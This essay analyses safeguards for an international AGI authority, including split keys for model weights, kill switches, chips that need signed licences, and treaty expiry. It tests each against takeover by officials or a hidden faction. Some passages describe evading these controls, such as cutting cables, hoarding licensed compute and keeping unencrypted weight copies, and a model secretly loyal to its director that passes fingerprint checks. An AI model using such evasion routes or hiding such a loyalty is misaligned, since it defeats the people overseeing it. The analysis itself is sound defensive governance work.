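Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of MacAskill's plan, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to split the encrypted model weights so that any six founders can unlock them. The method builds on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves infinitely many lines possible. It hides a secret number as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. If six holders are to be enough, the curve is a polynomial of degree five, so any six points determine it and five reveal nothing about the secret. The founders would probably split the key to the weights rather than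 the weights themselves, which are enormous.

Decryption requires six of the nine founders, so 84 different groups of six could do it, and any four founders can block it. The copy can still be opened if three founders lose their parts of the key, but if four do, nobody can ever open it again.

The split key protects a model only in storage. Chips need the weights in usable form to run the model, so once six founders have unlocked it, even all nine couldn't stop it by refusing further consent. A director-general who wouldn't leave would keep it running, and loyal engineers might save an unencrypted copy. If something else stopped the machines, restarting them would again take six founders, so an hour's power cut could become a lasting shutdown. But the authority's engineers would still have the code and data to train a new model, and no founder would hold any part of its key.

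### Kill switches

MacAskill's plan doesn't settle whether one founder acting alone could use its kill switch to stop every datacentre. Suppose it could, and that each of the nine founders has a 2 per cent chance a year of wrongly doing so because of a false alarm or a hacked account. If the mistakes are independent, at least one false stop would occur in about one year in six (1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17 per cent).

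Requiring more founders to agree reduces false stops but also makes it easier to obstruct a justified one. In a real takeover, some founders would believe the director-general's denials, and others might find that their switch no longer worked. The last two columns show the chance that a stop succeeds if each founder independently has a 50 or 20 per cent chance of acting.

| Founders who must agree | Years with a false stop | Real stop succeeds (50% each) | Real stop succeeds (20% each) |
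|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.8% | 87% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 98% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 91% | 26% |
| 6 | almost none | 25% | 0.3% |

Requiring two or three signatures for a stop looks about right if the founders are alert. If they are hard to convince, each extra signature makes a justified stop much less likely, and six would be far too many, though it is a sensible number for decryption. The founders' judgements would not be independent, since five of the nine share intelligence. The estimated rate of false stops is therefore too low, because one bad report could alarm several founders together, and the estimated rate of real stops is too high, because one good lie could reassure them all.

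A staggered rule might work better than any option in the table. One founder could stop the machines for two days, but keeping them off longer would require two more founders to agree. False stops would still happen in about one year in six, but each would usually last only two days.

The simplest off switch is a circuit breaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an emergency shutdown that disconnects a datacentre from both its main and its backup power. It warns that this harms other users if the building also houses important computing unrelated to AI, which is a reason to house the two separately. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete halt is too drastic for many threats, and proposes hardware that slows AI gradually and that the model cannot access. Nervous governments would surely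 find it easier to order a slowdown than a shutdown. But even at a tenth of its normal capacity, the world's largest AI project might be powerful enough for a director-general to seize power with it.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse any kill switches. In a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy that share. But if the other eight founders destroyed all the chips on their soil, the American half would keep running.

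Spreading the datacentres across the founders' territory keeps any one host country from capturing the whole project. It is less effective against a director-general who tries to seize power, because with machines in nine countries, the director-general needs only one host to hesitate to shut them down.

### Chips that stop without fresh permission

Somebody who controls a datacentre can disable a kill switch by cutting its cable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes chips that work only while they keep receiving permission, so cutting the cable would stop them.

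The design puts thousands of small circuits in every chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs to work. A circuit generates a random number and sends it out. Whoever holds the right cryptographic key signs the number and sends it back as a licence, which tops up the circuit's allowance. Every computation uses some of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when it runs out. Old licences can't be reused because the random number is new each time. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100, and anyone trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts they control.

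Petrie leaves open who should sign, but suggests dividing the key among several independent parties. Suppose an authority's chips needed licences signed by eight of the nine founders. Any two founders could then stop the chips by not signing. A director-general who cut the cables would also stop them, because the next licence couldn't arrive.

The delay before the chips stop depends on the length of the licence. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, so that a network failure doesn't halt everything. With a seven-day licence, a dismissed director-general would still have a week of full use, in which one copy of the AI, running at ten times human speed, could do about 210 working days of thinking. Because the licence limits computations rather than hours, the director-general could also make it last ten weeks by running a tenth of the chips at a time. One-hour licences would leave far less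 computation to hoard, but the chips would stop whenever a satellite link failed.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips that enforce internationally agreed rules and lock if the major states don't approve an update every few months. If all of those states must sign, any one of them can demand concessions from the rest by refusing. This is most dangerous when the state refusing has secretly unlocked its own chips. They propose letting a majority, or even a single state, extend the existing rules. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of the major states could be enough, so that nobody loses their chips unless all those states refuse to sign.

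These protections work well for states against one another, but they would help a rebellious authority, because a single government that sided with the officials could keep their machines running indefinitely. The authority's own chips need the opposite rule, under which a small minority can withhold permission.

Which chips the authority's officials hold keys to matters even more. If they alone signed licences for everybody's chips, they could disable any government's AI by letting its licences expire while renewing their own. This may be the most likely way for officials to become dangerous in a restricting authority like the one Scher and colleagues describe. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. That reluctance is useful here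 because it makes states less likely to let the officials control everybody's chips.

Shared keys could also control training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party had signed for that job. This would stop engineers from training a replacement for a model the founders had locked.

None of these safeguards exists yet. Ansari rates off-switches inside chips as still needing research and joint control of training as speculative, with no prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Somebody would also have to check the factories for tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every thousand finished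 devices, which would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). It would almost certainly catch a batch of 10,000, but a faction might need fewer than that.

### Safeguards inside the organisation

The measures in Forethought's report on coups mostly work earlier, by leaving people and AI systems in place that the director-general doesn't control. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that those suppliers not all build their products with one project's AI, because that project could then subvert every product. A restricting authority could meet this condition by buying its monitoring AI from one company and the AI that checks it from a competitor. A developing authority with a monopoly has no competitor to buy from. The closest it could come is to hire two companies, as MacAskill's plan allows, and have them train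 separate models with separate staff, but this would divide the chips and slow the work.

Forethought also says no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general has to work through them, or several people could have to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The same division of control would suit remote shutdown. If the staff in each host country controlled only the chips there, a director-general who wanted to switch off datacentres in nine countries would have to persuade nine teams. Forethought would also give autonomous weapons a hard-coded off-switch under human control, which would work even if training had failed to make the AI refuse to help with a coup.

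Information security usually protects an organisation from outsiders and junior staff. Forethought thinks it must also constrain the most senior executives. Using a model without safeguards might require several people's permission, and different human teams would run different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. Engineers would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short number calculated from its weights, and store it in several places. If every founder kept the fingerprint, its inspectors could confirm that the authority was running the model the council had approved. But this would show only that nobody had changed the model since it was fingerprinted, so a model that was already secretly loyal to the director-general would pass every check.

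The people trying to catch a model with a hidden loyalty should have AI as good as the authority's. Forethought proposes sharing AI that is good at strategy widely, including with foreign governments, and sharing AI that can do AI research with employees and auditors. Cyber capabilities would go first to those defending critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee military capabilities. An authority could give each member's experts its best model for auditing, but a model from the authority might share the hidden loyalty it was supposed to find. The experts would be better off using a model from the other contractor.

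People inside the authority must also be able to raise the alarm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is about an American government project, but two of its proposals would work well in an international authority. One would let technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger an emergency pause. The other would send urgent warnings through a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959. Within a year, CRITIC had cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. If an international authority copied this arrangement and put its own communications office in charge, the director-general could block warnings about their own conduct. Warnings should instead go directly to each founder's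 capital.

### Means that the states keep

The authority's own staff would install or maintain most of these devices, but states can also keep safeguards that they control themselves. Their intelligence agencies can keep watching the authority even after it has promised to be transparent, and their police and soldiers can cut power lines, occupy datacentres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A treaty could make bombing less harmful by placing datacentres far from cities. It could also let a minority of members, say 30 per cent (three of nine founders), disable the authority's chips remotely without approval from headquarters.

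These powers are valuable because a captured authority can't vote them away, but governments would want to use them for other things. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' computing power. They expect that states would seldom do this but would use the threat to bargain. An honest director-general would face the same threats as a dishonest one, and inspectors might be lenient with any country that could shut down the authority.

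The nine founders also differ in their ability to use force. Few could bomb a well-defended datacentre on another continent, and all would hesitate to bomb one in the United States. The smaller founders would depend on keys and on the breakers and police in their own territory.

### A treaty that runs out

MacAskill would make the founding treaty an interim one, which the members must replace within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. He took the idea from Intelsat, where it worked. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes and let an American company, COMSAT, manage the satellites. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969. These agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, and COMSAT had to stop managing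 the satellites by 1979.

So an expiry date can take power away, even from a superpower. But the transfer took nine years, and COMSAT could not have defied the American government with a few communications satellites. Five years after AGI, a disloyal director-general might have no need to negotiate. MacAskill's draft doesn't explain what happens if the deadline passes without a new treaty. If the old powers continue, the officials gain from every month of delay. If the powers lapse, the machines will still run unless somebody stops them. An expiry date would be much stronger if the founders also refused to sign chip licences that run past it.

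### How they fare against the three takeovers

A safeguard that works well against a director-general who openly refuses to give up emergency powers can be nearly useless against a faction that runs the authority's systems while a figurehead holds office.

| | Open defiance | Hidden faction | Officials backed by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds votes | Make the breach plain | Weak if the faction writes the briefings | The backer can block a motion |
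| Split weights | Prevent a restart | Prevent a restart | Fail while the model runs |
| Kill switches | Strong if they work | Strong once someone suspects | Fail on the American half |
| Expiring licences | Strong after a delay | Strong once someone suspects | Strong until the backer unlocks the chips |
| Several suppliers and shared models | Keep rival AI in being | The best way to raise suspicion | Help if some are outside the United States |
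| States' own force | Strong, with the host's help | Strong once someone suspects | Risks war |

Nearly every safeguard against a faction inside the authority works only once someone suspects the faction. Even if the four founding states had shutdown switches that worked perfectly, they would leave them unused for years if every report they read was reassuring. The states would do best to spend on separate auditors, rival models and a safe way for one worried engineer to contact a foreign ministry.

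American backing would defeat more of the safeguards than anything else. Soldiers can guard a breaker, and the United States can vote down a dismissal. Expiring licences would work longest, because soldiers can't sign new ones. But Petrie designed the licensing circuits mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and treats defending against a state that openly attacks chips it holds as a more ambitious goal. American companies also design most of the world's AI chips. The other founders should probably expect the licences to give them months of protection, during which they could withhold chip-making equipment and try to split the American government from the people it backs inside the authority.

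### The price in a real emergency

Safeguards that slow a usurper also slow an honest director-general. Suppose a dangerous AI is spreading and the authority needs six of its nine founders to approve a response. If each founder independently has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing within a day, the authority has a 73 per cent chance of getting approval in that time. If it needed all nine, the chance would be 4 per cent.

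Intelsat had a partial answer to deadlock. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, but for some of them the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice members took most decisions unanimously. Sixty days would be far too long in an AI emergency, but the same principle might work for narrow, temporary measures if the threshold fell within hours. A director-general seeking power would learn to stall until it fell.

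A more promising approach is to make the authority's systems easy to stop and their powers hard to expand. Two or three founders could halt a system, but six would have to agree before it did anything new to a member's chips. This rule would slow an honest authority somewhat, but much less than it would hinder a dishonest one.

A button that lets two founders halt the enforcement AI has one serious flaw, because halting is sometimes the riskier choice. If the enforcement AI were the only thing preventing a secret project from building superintelligence, that project's government would badly want two founders to press the button, and might bribe or deceive them. The more the world relied on the authority, the more harm an unnecessary halt would do, and the more reluctant each founder would be to order a necessary one. Making halts expire automatically after a short time would help with both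 problems, as would throttling the AI instead of stopping it. Neither would help if the authority had only hours to catch the secret project.

### Who could remove them later

A safeguard has to survive until it is needed, perhaps twenty years after the treaty. Under MacAskill's plan, amending the treaty is a major decision, so the voting rules would be fairly hard to change. The physical safeguards would be easier to lose. Each of the nine kill switches gives hackers another way to shut down the project, so a director-general could reasonably propose routing them all through one secure office. The founders would also notice a broken switch only by testing it. If each founder tested its switch once a year, a secretly disconnected switch would go unnoticed for six months on average, and each real test would interrupt the project's work.

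Keys built into chips are more durable. In Petrie's design, the factory wires them permanently into the circuit, so no later order from headquarters can replace them. But they last only as long as the chips. New chip models come out every year or two, and somebody would have to insist on including the circuits in each one, despite objections from engineers who would rather use the space for something else and customers who had never seen a licence refused. By then, a developing authority might also be designing its own chips.

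States could give up their own means of resistance without the director-general asking them to. A finance minister looking for savings might cut a national team of auditors that had found nothing in ten years, or a stock of ageing chips kept for an emergency that had never come.
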